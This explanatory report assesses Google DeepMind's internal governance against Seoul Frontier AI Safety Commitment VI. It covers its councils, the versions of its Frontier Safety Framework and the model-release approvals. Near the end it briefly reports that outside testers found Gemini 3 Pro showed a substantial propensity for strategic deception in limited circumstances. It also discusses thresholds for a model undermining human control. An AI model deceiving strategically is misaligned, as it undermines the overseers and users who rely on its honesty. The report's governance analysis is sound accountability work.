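# Google DeepMind's internal governance and Seoul commitment VI

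## What commitment VI asks and what would count as keeping it

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are eight voluntary promises about how companies develop and release their most capable AI models. Sixteen companies, including Google, made them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, co-hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea. Under commitment VI, a company promises to have internal rules about who is accountable for safety, keep those rules under review, and give the people responsible for safety enough resources to do the job. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, develops the Gemini models, so whether Google has kept commitment VI depends mostly on how that laboratory makes decisions and who above it can overrule them.

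### What the companies agreed in Seoul

The UK government's press release announcing the deal, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists signatories including American developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as Zhipu.ai in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025.

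In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the eight commitments fall under three outcomes. Commitments I to V come under the first, which is about managing risk:

- I: assess a model's risks across its life, including before release.
- II: set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and watch how close each model is to them.
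- III: explain how safeguards will keep risks within those thresholds.
- IV: set out what the company will do if a model crosses a threshold, up to not developing or releasing it at all.
- V: keep investing in the ability to do all of this.

Commitment VI stands alone under the second outcome, accountability. The third outcome is transparency:

- VII: tell the public how the company is carrying out I to VI, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.
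- VIII: explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing the risks, the company's safety framework and its adherence to that framework.

A safety framework is a company's published set of rules for finding and handling severe risks from its most capable models. Publishing one was the only task with a deadline, and it was due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Companies face no penalty for breaking the commitments. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them in the UK government's press release but said that regulation would have to accompany voluntary commitments.

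### Google DeepMind's position and vocabulary

Google DeepMind is a research laboratory under Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to the Yonhap agency in KPL's *Republic of Korea partners with Google DeepMind for AI-led science innovation project* (2026). The Seoul press release lists the signatory as "Google / Google DeepMind", but the commitments themselves list only "Google", so the promise covers more than the laboratory.

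Decision-making about Google DeepMind's models extends beyond the laboratory to the rest of Google. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Google DeepMind forum called Launch Review approves the release of models, while Google uses other channels to review the many applications built on them. An advisory group, the AGI Futures Council, brings together Google's senior managers and members of Alphabet's board to consider the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence. Good governance inside the laboratory would not be enough to determine what happens when another part of Google puts a model into a product.

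Google's safety framework is the Frontier Safety Framework, and three of its terms recur in any discussion of who decides what. The definitions here follow version 3.1, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026):

- A Critical Capability Level (CCL) is a level of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nothing were done to reduce it. One example is the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.
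- An alert threshold is a warning mark, slightly below a CCL, that flags when a model may reach the CCL before its next assessment.
- A safety case is a written argument, open to review, that the company has brought the severe risks from a model at a CCL down to an acceptable level.

These terms match the Seoul text fairly well. CCLs serve as the thresholds in commitment II, and alert thresholds help track how close a model is to reaching them. A safety case gives the grounds for proceeding under commitment IV. Commitment VI is relevant because someone has to read that safety case and be able to reject it.

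### The parts of commitment VI

Commitment VI is a single sentence. Its main duty is to adhere to "the commitments outlined in I-V", both by "developing and continuously reviewing internal accountability and governance frameworks" and by assigning roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources to do so". This gives five things to check, all loosely worded.

Commitment VI's main duty is to keep commitments I to V, so a company that released a frontier model without assessing its risks would break both I and VI, even if its committees looked good on paper. But this duty can be no firmer than those five commitments. The phrase "as appropriate" qualifies three duties in I and II, and each company sets its own thresholds, so it writes much of the standard it has to meet. Commitment VI does not cover VII and VIII, so a company that publishes too little may break its commitment to transparency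 without breaking VI.

The signatories of commitment VI agreed to have a governance framework, which sets out who makes decisions and who is accountable for them. This is easy to confuse with a safety framework, which covers risks and thresholds. A company could publish a detailed safety framework with very little governance behind it. The signatories did not agree on any minimum for governance, such as a board committee, reviewers independent of the product teams, or a power of veto, so an internal memo making one vice-president responsible would arguably be enough.

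Commitment VI asks companies to review their internal accountability and governance frameworks continuously. In practice this means reviewing them repeatedly, and the Seoul text doesn't say how often. Google has said it will review its own Frontier Safety Framework at least once a year, including whether the company has adhered to it. Outsiders can partly check this because new versions are dated, and Google published four between May 2024 and April 2026. A new version is good evidence that Google reconsidered its risk rules, but weaker evidence that it reconsidered who applies them.

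The assignment of roles and responsibilities is in principle the simplest part to verify. Each of commitments I to V should have a person or body responsible for it. But the companies did not promise to publish the assignments, and it would be hard to tell a real allocation from a general statement that responsibilities exist.

Commitment VI asks companies to assign "sufficient resources" but doesn't specify a budget, number of staff or share of computing power. The closest it comes to a test is the phrase "to do so", which ties the resources to keeping commitments I to V. If a company skipped an assessment because its evaluators ran out of time, its resources were insufficient. The absence of such a failure doesn't show that resources are sufficient, because a company can underfund its safety staff for years before anything visibly goes wrong. To judge resources directly, an outsider would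 want to know how many people run the evaluations, how much computing power they get, and how long they have before a launch.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are more exacting about thresholds than about commitment VI. They include a note that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached," but no such note for commitment VI.

### Who checks

The UK and Republic of Korea governments appointed no body to verify any of the eight commitments, and a company can answer commitment VIII by saying that outsiders play no part, because the text includes the words "if at all". Commitment VII does provide for sharing more detail privately with trusted actors, including the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. For Google that is the United States, which was not one of the two governments that announced the pledge.

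In July 2025 a British MP asked what the government was doing to help ensure that signatories honoured their commitments. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected them to stand by their agreements, and that the UK's AI Security Institute was in ongoing discussions with all major developers about putting their frameworks into practice (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Officials may well learn a good deal from these discussions, but Clark did not describe them as a check on compliance or indicate that the public would learn the results.

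That leaves outsiders working from public material. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scoring 16 companies on the eight commitments they had made to the White House in 2023. They wrote a detailed rubric and applied it to what each company had publicly disclosed about its behaviour. The method is workable, but it measures disclosure, so a company may get credit for an idle safety committee it describes well online and none for an excellent one it never mentions. This problem is worse for commitment VI than for a promise to publish something, because most of what matters for VI happens in meetings.

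### Stronger and weaker evidence

Public evidence about a company's internal governance varies a great deal in strength. From weakest to strongest, an outsider might learn that:

1. A body exists. The company has named a council or forum. This costs almost nothing to announce, and the council may rarely meet.
2. Its powers are written down. A document sets out what the body decides and whether it can refuse. Small differences in wording count here. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has the decisions of Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council "inform releases", which is a weaker power than approving them.
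3. A decision is traceable to it. Some record connects the body to a particular model on a particular date, so the written powers were used at least once.
4. It has stopped or changed a release. The body imposed a cost on the company, in delay or lost features, and the company accepted it.
5. An independent party has confirmed this. Someone with access to the records and no stake in the answer has checked the company's account.

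A known veto of a launch is strong evidence that a council is effective, but the lack of one has several possible explanations. The council may never have reviewed a model that needed stopping. Product teams may fix problems early because they expect a refusal, in which case the council is working well without having to veto anything. Companies also have commercial reasons not to disclose a cancelled launch. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the lack of a known veto whether a council is effective.

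The value of outside confirmation is limited by what the outsider was able to see. An auditor who confirmed only that a council exists would add little to the company's own announcement.

### Keeping the pledge without changing anything

Google had much of this in place before Seoul. It published the first version of the Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the pledge. On the eve of the summit, Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance described the framework as recently introduced (Lue, 2024, *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit*). Google DeepMind had also described its approach to seven areas of safety to the British government in 2023, before that government hosted an earlier AI summit at Bletchley Park (Google DeepMind, 2023, *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response*).

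None of this counts against Google. Commitment VI concerns what a company has in place, so a council founded in 2023 that still does its job satisfies it as well as one founded after the summit. The UK government allowed for this when it announced that companies would publish safety frameworks "where they have not done so already". In *Global AI tech companies unite in historic safety commitments for AI development*, a commentator from the security consultancy NCC Group also observed that the outcomes matched what most frontier companies were already doing.

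A council that predates the pledge cannot show that the pledge had any effect. Showing that would require a change made after 21 May 2024 and some reason to think Google would not have made it anyway. The second version of the Framework is a fair test case. It came out on 4 February 2025, the week before the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline may have mattered. But Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) attributes the update to the company's work with outside experts and its experience of applying the first version to models such as Gemini 2.0. Both explanations could be true, and the public record doesn't show how much each contributed.

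### How Google has described its own adherence

Google's statements about the Seoul commitments have mostly been brief and general. In the February 2025 announcement, Google DeepMind called them "an important step" towards common standards and hoped that the new Framework would contribute further. Two months later, Google described its internal governance at some length in its report under the G7's Hiroshima process, a questionnaire about how AI developers manage risk. As examples of voluntary commitments it had signed, it listed an accord on deceptive AI in elections and a set of child safety principles, but not the Seoul commitments.

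Google DeepMind made its most direct claim of compliance after 60 British lawmakers accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments in an open letter in August 2025. The company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a model card, the document that explains how a developer built and tested a model, and had published a six-page one three weeks later. A spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, some of them by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

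That argument was about transparency and testing, so it settles little about commitment VI. It is indirectly relevant, though, because keeping commitment VI includes keeping commitment I, which requires Google to assess a model's risks before release. During those three weeks, the public had no model card from which to judge whether Google had done so for this model.

Google came closest to the wording of commitment VI in version 3.1 of the Framework (17 April 2026), where it wrote that responsibilities for assessing and reducing risk are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". The passage names no council, post or person, so it is weaker than every kind of evidence in the list above.

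Ten days later Google DeepMind announced a partnership with South Korea's science ministry, mostly on scientific research, training and a new AI campus in Seoul. Google DeepMind's *Announcing our partnership with the Republic of Korea* (2026) does not discuss Google's internal governance. It mentions the summit commitments in one sentence, which states that "following" them, the company will work with the Korean AI Safety Institute on research and best practices.

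## The councils and forums that review Google DeepMind's models

Google has named at least six internal bodies that review its AI models or advise on their risks. It describes only one of them, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, as approving model releases.

| Body | Where it sits | Part in a model's release | Existed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) | Google DeepMind | Recommends whether to proceed, and on what conditions | 2018 |
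| AGI Safety Council (ASC) | Google DeepMind | Recommends safety measures | February 2025 |
| Launch Review forum | Google DeepMind | Approves it | February 2026 |
| Responsible AI Council | Google | Assesses novel and high-risk issues | October 2023 |
| Trust & Compliance Council | Google | Unclear | February 2025 |
| AGI Futures Council | Google and Alphabet's board | None described; advises on long-term questions | February 2026 |

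Google may have founded some of these bodies well before the dates in the last column, but only the RSC and the Responsible AI Council are known to predate the Seoul summit of May 2024.

### The Responsibility and Safety Council

The RSC is the best documented of the six. In October 2023 Google DeepMind told the British government that the council had held regular review meetings for more than five years. Its members were a rotating set of senior leaders, meant to represent the laboratory's teams and functions. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) named its co-chairs as Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its senior director of responsibility.

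According to the 2023 account, before the council meets, a team called Responsible Development and Innovation works out whether a proposed model, or an update to an existing one, could pose ethical or safety risks. If it could, the team and the model's developers write an Ethics and Safety Assessment, which sets out the specific risks and benefits, how they might come about, and what the developers plan to do about the risks. The team and the developers update it as the model develops. The RSC reads the assessment alongside test results and recommends whether the laboratory should go on developing or deploying the model. It can also recommend conditions.

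Reviewing a model during development makes sense, because safeguards are easier to add before the company has settled on a launch date. But the council depends on other people for its information. The developers help write the main document it reads, and the Responsible Development and Innovation team judges which models need one. If that team misjudges a model or doesn't know enough about it, the RSC could miss problems with the model too.

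Google DeepMind gave the British government one example of the council's influence. It said the RSC acted as a catalyst for SynthID, a safeguard that puts a hidden watermark in AI-generated content. Google has not disclosed a case where the RSC held back a model, and it does not publish the council's minutes, votes or full membership.

Ibrahim, who co-chairs the council, is the chief operating officer. She is senior enough that product teams can't easily ignore her, but she also helps run the organisation whose models the council reviews.

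### The AGI Safety Council

Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist and one of its co-founders, leads the ASC. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. The council analyses the risks of such systems and recommends safety measures. According to Dragan and colleagues, it also works closely with the RSC to judge AGI research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, the company's general rules for which AI it will build. Legg co-wrote that description with three colleagues, so it is first-hand but not independent.

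The two councils overlap, and it is unclear what happens if they disagree. If the ASC thought a model needed stronger monitoring and the RSC was content to proceed, somebody else would have to choose, because both councils give recommendations.

### The company-wide councils

Google also has review bodies outside Google DeepMind, including the Responsible AI Council. Google DeepMind said in 2023 that the council included senior executives and assessed novel and high-risk issues in model development and deployment.

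Less is known about the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The February 2025 version of the Frontier Safety Framework lists it, along with the RSC and the ASC, among the bodies that could approve a response plan. A response plan is what the company decides to do once a model reaches an alert threshold. It is unclear who leads the council, who sits on it, what else it does, or whether it has any connection to the Responsible AI Council.

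### Who approves a release

Google gave two accounts of its governance ten months apart, and they emphasise different bodies. The first is its April 2025 filing under the G7's Hiroshima process, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In it, Google called the RSC "Google DeepMind's governance body" and said it reviews a model at two points. The council first reads the initial ethics and safety assessment of new capabilities and gives the developers feedback. It later reviews results from assurance evaluations, which are tests run for reviewers rather than to help developers improve the model. Its decisions then "inform releases".

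The second account is in the February 2026 progress report, where Google wrote that the Launch Review forum "approves model releases". The passage on governance forums also covers the AGI Futures Council, but not the RSC or the ASC.

There is little evidence that Google has sidelined its two safety councils. The passage is one paragraph in a long report for the general public, and it focuses on launches. The two accounts are also compatible. If the RSC's decisions only inform a release, someone else must approve it, and the Launch Review forum could have been doing so all along. On this reading, the RSC's job hasn't changed, and Google has only named the body that the RSC advises.

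Neither passage explains how the RSC's view reaches the forum, or whether the forum can approve a model over the council's objection. This matters a lot for commitment VI. If the council's objections normally stop a launch, it is a serious check even if its formal role is advisory. It is closer to an internal consultant if the forum's members can hear an objection and approve the model anyway.

The 2026 account is an improvement in one respect, because it names the body that approves models. But it doesn't identify the Launch Review forum's chair or members, or the evidence they need to approve a model. In the same report's case study of Gemini 3, Google refers readers to a separate document on why "we ultimately deemed it safe to deploy". The case study doesn't attribute that judgment to the forum or to anyone else.

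The filing also comes closest to addressing the continuous review that commitment VI requires. Responding to the OECD's question about when, and under what circumstances, it updates its policies, Google said that it had evolved its AI Principles and recently updated the Frontier Safety Framework, and that its system of reviews was designed to support continuous improvement. It gave no timetable and named no event that would trigger a change to the councils themselves.

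The filing contains one piece of evidence backed by an outside check. Google reported that Google Cloud, the Gemini app and Google Workspace held certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Companies normally get these certificates by passing an external audit. Google DeepMind is not on the list, so the certificates cover the management of products built on the models, not the RSC or the Launch Review forum.

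### The route to Alphabet's board

The AGI Futures Council, whose members include directors, is the clearest link between this system and Alphabet's board. Google says the council makes recommendations to both the board and management. Its topics include priorities for technical safety and security, spreading the benefits of AI widely, ambitious scientific projects, and international standards.

That description of the council does not include reviewing particular models. Directors also sit on the council, which makes recommendations to the board, so they are partly advising themselves. This probably makes the board more likely to consider the council's advice, but it also means the council's scrutiny is hardly independent.

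The public description of how a release is approved therefore stops at the Launch Review forum. Above that forum, ordinary corporate authority applies. Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Google and Alphabet and answers to Alphabet's board, which could presumably stop a release through him. Google has not described a procedure for bringing a release to the board's attention, such as a rule that unresolved objections from the RSC must be referred to it.

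Google's leaders used their authority over the laboratory in August 2026 to change who runs it. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's co-founder and chief executive, would move to an advisory role and Koray Kavukcuoglu would lead it. Three Google DeepMind engineers, speaking anonymously in Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), objected that the laboratory was losing its chief executive without getting a new one. They saw Google partly absorbing the laboratory, and power shifting from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. One called the change a "small step" in a continuing trend.

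The engineers were talking about the laboratory's independence in general, not about safety reviews. But the RSC consists of the laboratory's own senior leaders, so it may have less say in decisions about Gemini if more of them move to Mountain View.

### The responsibility team's move to global affairs

Later that month the Wall Street Journal's Erin Woo reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of roughly 90 people from Google DeepMind to Google's global affairs organisation, which runs lobbying and public policy. The newspaper had seen the internal email announcing the change, according to the summary in Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that the move was part of a wider reorganisation due in early September.

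The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, meaning roughly whether a model could help someone make or use weapons of these kinds. It also studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. The weapons testing matters most for the Seoul commitments because it helps Google judge how close a model is to a CCL.

Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to transfer to research groups that were staying in Google DeepMind, and Shopifreaks relayed that managers refused. DIGITIMES also described internal concern that the team would become worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, from the whistleblower support group Blueprint for Free Speech, described much the same fears. Google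 replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

These accounts date from around the announcement, so they record what staff expected to happen. Staff had other reasons to be unhappy that year, including the change of leadership and, for some, the company's military work. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes campaigning against the military work. But the objections to this move were specific, and some of those who objected were willing to change jobs to avoid it.

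It is unclear whether the reorganisation changed the RSC's chairs or its remit. King co-chaired the council in April 2025 as senior director of responsibility. If her job moved with the team, the council could have a co-chair from outside the laboratory. It is also unclear whether the 90 people include the Responsible Development and Innovation team, which prepares the RSC's assessments. If they do, Google has moved that team into a different part of the company from the council.

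### Roles and resources after the move

There is a decent case for what Google did. Many products that use Gemini come from outside Google DeepMind, and a central team may find it easier to follow a model into them. Contrary to the staff's argument, the change may also make the testers more independent, because inside the laboratory they ultimately answered to people under pressure to release the next Gemini model. Banks keep risk officers outside the trading desks for much the same reason.

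The comparison is flawed because global affairs is not a risk department. The team's new managers belong to the organisation that deals with governments on Google's behalf. If the team found that a new model gave real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, these managers might push hard for a fix, since they would have to handle any scandal. They might also prefer a report with softer wording, or no written report at all. Google could have avoided this problem by having the team report to internal audit or to a committee of the board.

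Google made a similar move in 2022, when it put an earlier AI ethics team, known as RESIN, into the compliance unit of the same global affairs division. According to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, the company said the change made governance more centralised, while some members feared that their work would shift towards protecting Google rather than preventing harm to consumers. Google later restructured the team again. This history makes it harder to dismiss the same fear in 2026 as a reaction to something new, though it doesn't prove that the fear was right.

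The concern about access is the stronger one, and the best argument for it comes from Google itself. In April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, the company moved Responsible AI teams from its research division into Google DeepMind. *Building for our AI future* says this was for them "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The same announcement reported that other responsibility teams had moved to a central Trust and Safety group, so Google was never committed to keeping everyone in the laboratory. But closeness matters in testing for weapons risks, because testers need early versions of a model, some warning of what developers are about to add, and engineers who will answer their questions. Google's reported reply to staff was about coordination between responsibility teams, which doesn't address testers' access to models and developers.

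None of this appears to break commitment VI, since Google can put the roles anywhere in the company. A reorganisation could even count as reviewing its governance. Meeting the "roles" part depends on whether somebody still has clear responsibility for the weapons tests and for taking a bad result to the Launch Review forum. If that person now works in global affairs and the forum is in Google DeepMind, the result has to pass from one part of the company to another before anyone can act on it.

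On "resources", the reports describe a transfer rather than a cut, and 90 people is a substantial team. That figure, one of the few on Google DeepMind's safety staffing to have become public, came from a newspaper, not from Google. The move may matter little if the team still gets each Gemini model well before launch. But if it starts getting models late, or learning about new capabilities after the developers have finished, Google could be less able to assess its models' risks before release, even with the same 90 people.

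## How the Frontier Safety Framework assigns decisions

A worrying result from one of Google's weapons-related tests should lead to a series of decisions. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) divides these decisions among three parties, none of which Google identifies. "We" make the technical findings, an "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the Framework itself.

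### Whether a model needs an assessment

Google carries out a critical capability assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. The assessment measures how close the model is to a CCL or to a Tracked Capability Level (TCL), a lower threshold that Google added in version 3.1 for harm that is significant but not severe.

Under version 3.1, Google decides whether to repeat the assessment for later versions of the same model. It repeats the assessment if the new version is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) required only the first condition and gave the second as the reason for it. The added condition could save effort on harmless changes, since a model that has become much better at translation may not need new weapons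 tests. But it also allows Google to find a version meaningfully more capable and not reassess it. Version 3.1 does not prevent the people who justified the original release from making that decision.

Google can also skip the assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers. The governance function must first find that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a CCL or TCL. This is reasonable in principle, because measuring a model's abilities matters less if the result wouldn't change the decision. However, the glossary defines these deployments as small, private releases to particular groups, without reference to the model's abilities.

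The first release of Gemini 4 Argon seems to fit that definition. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google was withholding Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being. Kovacs's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026) described its initial release to a group of trusted cyber defenders. There is no sign that Google used the exemption. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has sections assessing the model against CCLs for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

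### When a model reaches an alert threshold

If a model reaches an alert threshold, Google works out how close the model is to the CCL and analyses the risk, with help from internal and outside experts "as needed". It then draws up a response plan, which usually consists of safeguards. Version 3.1 doesn't assign anyone to approve the plan.

This matters because the plan can include changing the alert threshold itself, if Google judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL. There can be good reasons to change it, since the original threshold may have been a poor guess, and an alert that every model triggers isn't much use. But a team that wants to launch has an interest in changing the threshold, so someone outside that team should have to agree.

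### Who accepts the remaining risk

The governance function's main decision comes before deployment. If a model has reached a CCL or TCL for misuse, Google can't release it externally until the function finds the remaining risk acceptable. For a model at a CCL, the function also has to consider a safety case.

The same rule applies to models that reach a threshold for automating AI research or for misalignment, which here means the risk of a model undermining human control. For these models, the rule also covers high-risk internal deployments, in which Google employees use a model in ways that could enable a severe threat. Google's examples of such uses are building its internal security infrastructure and automating AI research.

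Under the internal rule, employees could use a model for AI research before anyone has assessed whether it needs the governance function's review. The only assessment Google promises for every new frontier model comes before the first external release, and Google otherwise runs its risk process "as appropriate" during development.

If a model reaches no threshold, Google deems its risk acceptable under the Framework without involving the governance function, though the model would still need ordinary launch approval. The technical finding is about as important as the acceptance decision, because the people who interpret the tests determine whether the governance function has a decision to make.

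The acceptance test leaves Google a lot of discretion. For misuse, Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, what other public models can do and how well they are protected, and how often related harm has occurred. It sets no numerical limit and does not weight these factors. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

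The comparison with other companies' models gives Google the most discretion. If a rival already offers a similarly capable model with weak safeguards, Google can argue that releasing its own adds little risk. This may well be true, since someone who wants help with a cyberattack will use whichever model provides it. But every company can make the same argument. If Google releases a model with modest safeguards because a rival's model is just as dangerous, and the rival then sees no point in improving its own safeguards, neither company fixes the problem, even though each decision looks nearly harmless. Google leaves this comparison out of the equivalent list for AI research and misalignment, probably because much of that danger comes from how Google itself uses the model.

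Google has similar discretion over security. It recommends a level of protection for each CCL, mainly to stop people stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and may be able to remove its safeguards. But Google can accept less than the recommended level if that matches the protection of comparable models, or if Google judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

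### After release

Google may revise a safety case after release, for example if an incident reveals a weakness. It must send material updates to the governance function for review. Version 3.1 doesn't specify who decides whether an update is material, or whether the function can withdraw a model whose risk it no longer accepts.

Google assesses the Framework and its own adherence to it every year, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that either has been materially undermined. The corporate governance bodies then review the assessment and any new version of the Framework. Google doesn't promise to publish the assessment or to use independent assessors, so the people who apply the Framework may also judge whether they followed it.

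The last decision is whether to tell a government. Google "aim[s]" to share information with the appropriate authorities if a model has reached a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", but it doesn't specify who decides this or how quickly. Disclosure also depends on the earlier decisions. If the governance function has narrowly accepted a model's remaining risk, Google has little reason to call that risk "unmitigated", so governments may never learn about these borderline cases.

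### How the four versions compare

| | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a response plan | Not specified | Bodies "such as" the ASC, the RSC and/or the Trust & Compliance Council | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who reviews a model at a CCL before deployment | Not specified | "Appropriate corporate governance body" | "Appropriate governance function" | "Appropriate governance function" |
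| Internal use that needs this review | None | None | Large-scale | High-risk |
| Check on how Google applies the Framework | None specified | Periodic review by the ASC | Yearly assessment | Yearly assessment |
| Pausing development | One of the stated responses | Possible | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), the first version, had no governance section. Google wrote only that "we will formulate a response plan". It called the document exploratory and aimed to implement it by early 2025. Google was more precise about timing, aiming to test its models every time effective compute, a measure of the computing power behind them, grew sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The later versions have no such numbers.

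Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) is the only version that names councils, but its use of "such as" and "and/or" would have let Google send a plan to one of the three councils or to a different body. It also does not name the body that had to find a safety case adequate before general release. Google has therefore never publicly named, in any version, who decides whether a model at a CCL can be released.

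Version 3.0 made a narrower but still important cut. It removed version 2.0's list of the councils likely to approve a response plan, and the provision making Shane Legg's ASC responsible for reviewing how Google implemented the Framework. That provision had given outsiders an identifiable person to ask. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced version 3.0 as Google's "most comprehensive approach yet".

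Google may have dropped the names because councils change and a published document can quickly become outdated. It could have listed the names in a dated annex instead.

Version 3.0 also improved on version 2.0, which required a safety case review only before general availability. Version 3.0 required one before any external deployment of a model at a misuse or AI research CCL and, for the AI research CCLs, before large-scale internal deployments as well. Covering internal deployments closed a serious gap, because a company could do a lot of damage with a model it never released. The yearly assessment of adherence was also new, and it is more regular than the ASC's "periodic" review, though less is known about who does it.

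Version 3.1 replaced "large-scale" internal use with "high-risk" internal use. This is probably better, since a few engineers using a model to rebuild Google's security systems could be more dangerous than thousands using it to summarise documents. But whether a use is high-risk is easier to dispute than whether it is large-scale. Google also made the acceptance test somewhat firmer by removing the words "for example", which had introduced the conditions for accepting a model at a CCL in version 3.0.

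The framework has become less explicit about pausing development. Under version 1.0, if safeguards weren't ready, Google "would" pause deployment or development or add other protocols, such as more precise tests. Under version 2.0, a response plan "may" include a pause, and the two later versions don't mention one. A pause in deployment is still implied when the governance function withholds its approval, and the security conditions still apply to further development. But commitment IV also covers not developing a model at all, which Google addressed more clearly in 2024.

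Version 3.1 added a three-sentence section on governance, which *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls "thin". The section says in general terms that responsibilities are allocated. It also mentions "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures", which suggests that staff can take an unresolved problem to someone more senior. Google doesn't explain what would trigger an escalation or who would hear it.

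In July 2026, version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework was still the latest on Google DeepMind's list. Two months later, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) described tracked tiers and a higher level of security, both of which were already in version 3.1.

### The cyber alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks while version 2.0 was in force, so at least one governance body should have approved a response plan. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) later confirmed that 2.5 Pro had not reached the CCL and said that Google would "continue to deploy mitigations in this domain", so safeguards were presumably part of the response. Its account of the alert doesn't describe the plan or mention who approved it.

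It gives much more detail about the tests. Google used 12 hacking challenges meant to be difficult for an experienced professional. It counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 100 attempts for Gemini 2.5 Pro, or 75 for Gemini 3 Pro. The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Google then used 13 harder challenges that simulate complete attacks, and Gemini 3 Pro couldn't finish any of them. Cybersecurity experts reviewed the results and determined that the model was above the alert threshold but below the CCL.

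The experts found that Gemini 3 Pro had reached no CCL, so the Framework did not require Google to produce a safety case or get the governance function's approval for one. The decisive evidence came from the second, harder set of challenges. It makes sense to bring in a harder test once a model has nearly mastered the old one, but Google described its results on the second set as preliminary.

The same report says that Google at first couldn't rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After further analysis, Google concluded that the model was below the CCL. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, so version 2.0 of the Framework applied to this model as well. Google then revised the Framework, and under version 3.0 Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach even the alert threshold, although it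 did better than Deep Think on a benchmark of biology skills.

Google says the new version of the Framework is better calibrated to real-world harm. That may be right, because answering questions about biology is different from doing laboratory work. Google also kept its safeguards in place as a precaution. But the revision changed whether a model set off an alert. The people who approve revisions can therefore affect safety decisions as much as those who approve launches, and Google does not name either group.

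### Who approved the later models

Google DeepMind ends the Gemini 3 Pro report by stating that the launch decision was "reviewed and approved through Google's internal decision making processes". It does not name the council or forum that approved the launch, or give the date of approval. The Launch Review forum, which Google first described publicly three months later, was probably part of those processes.

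Outside testers helped assess Gemini 3 Pro but had no say in the decision. One group found that the model had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's staff decided how much this finding mattered. Its experts reviewed the finding and concluded, perhaps correctly, that severe harm was very unlikely, because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its situation.

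Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports another cyber alert. Google did extra testing because the previous model had already passed the threshold, and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable but still below the CCL. The card doesn't mention who made that judgment or who approved the release.

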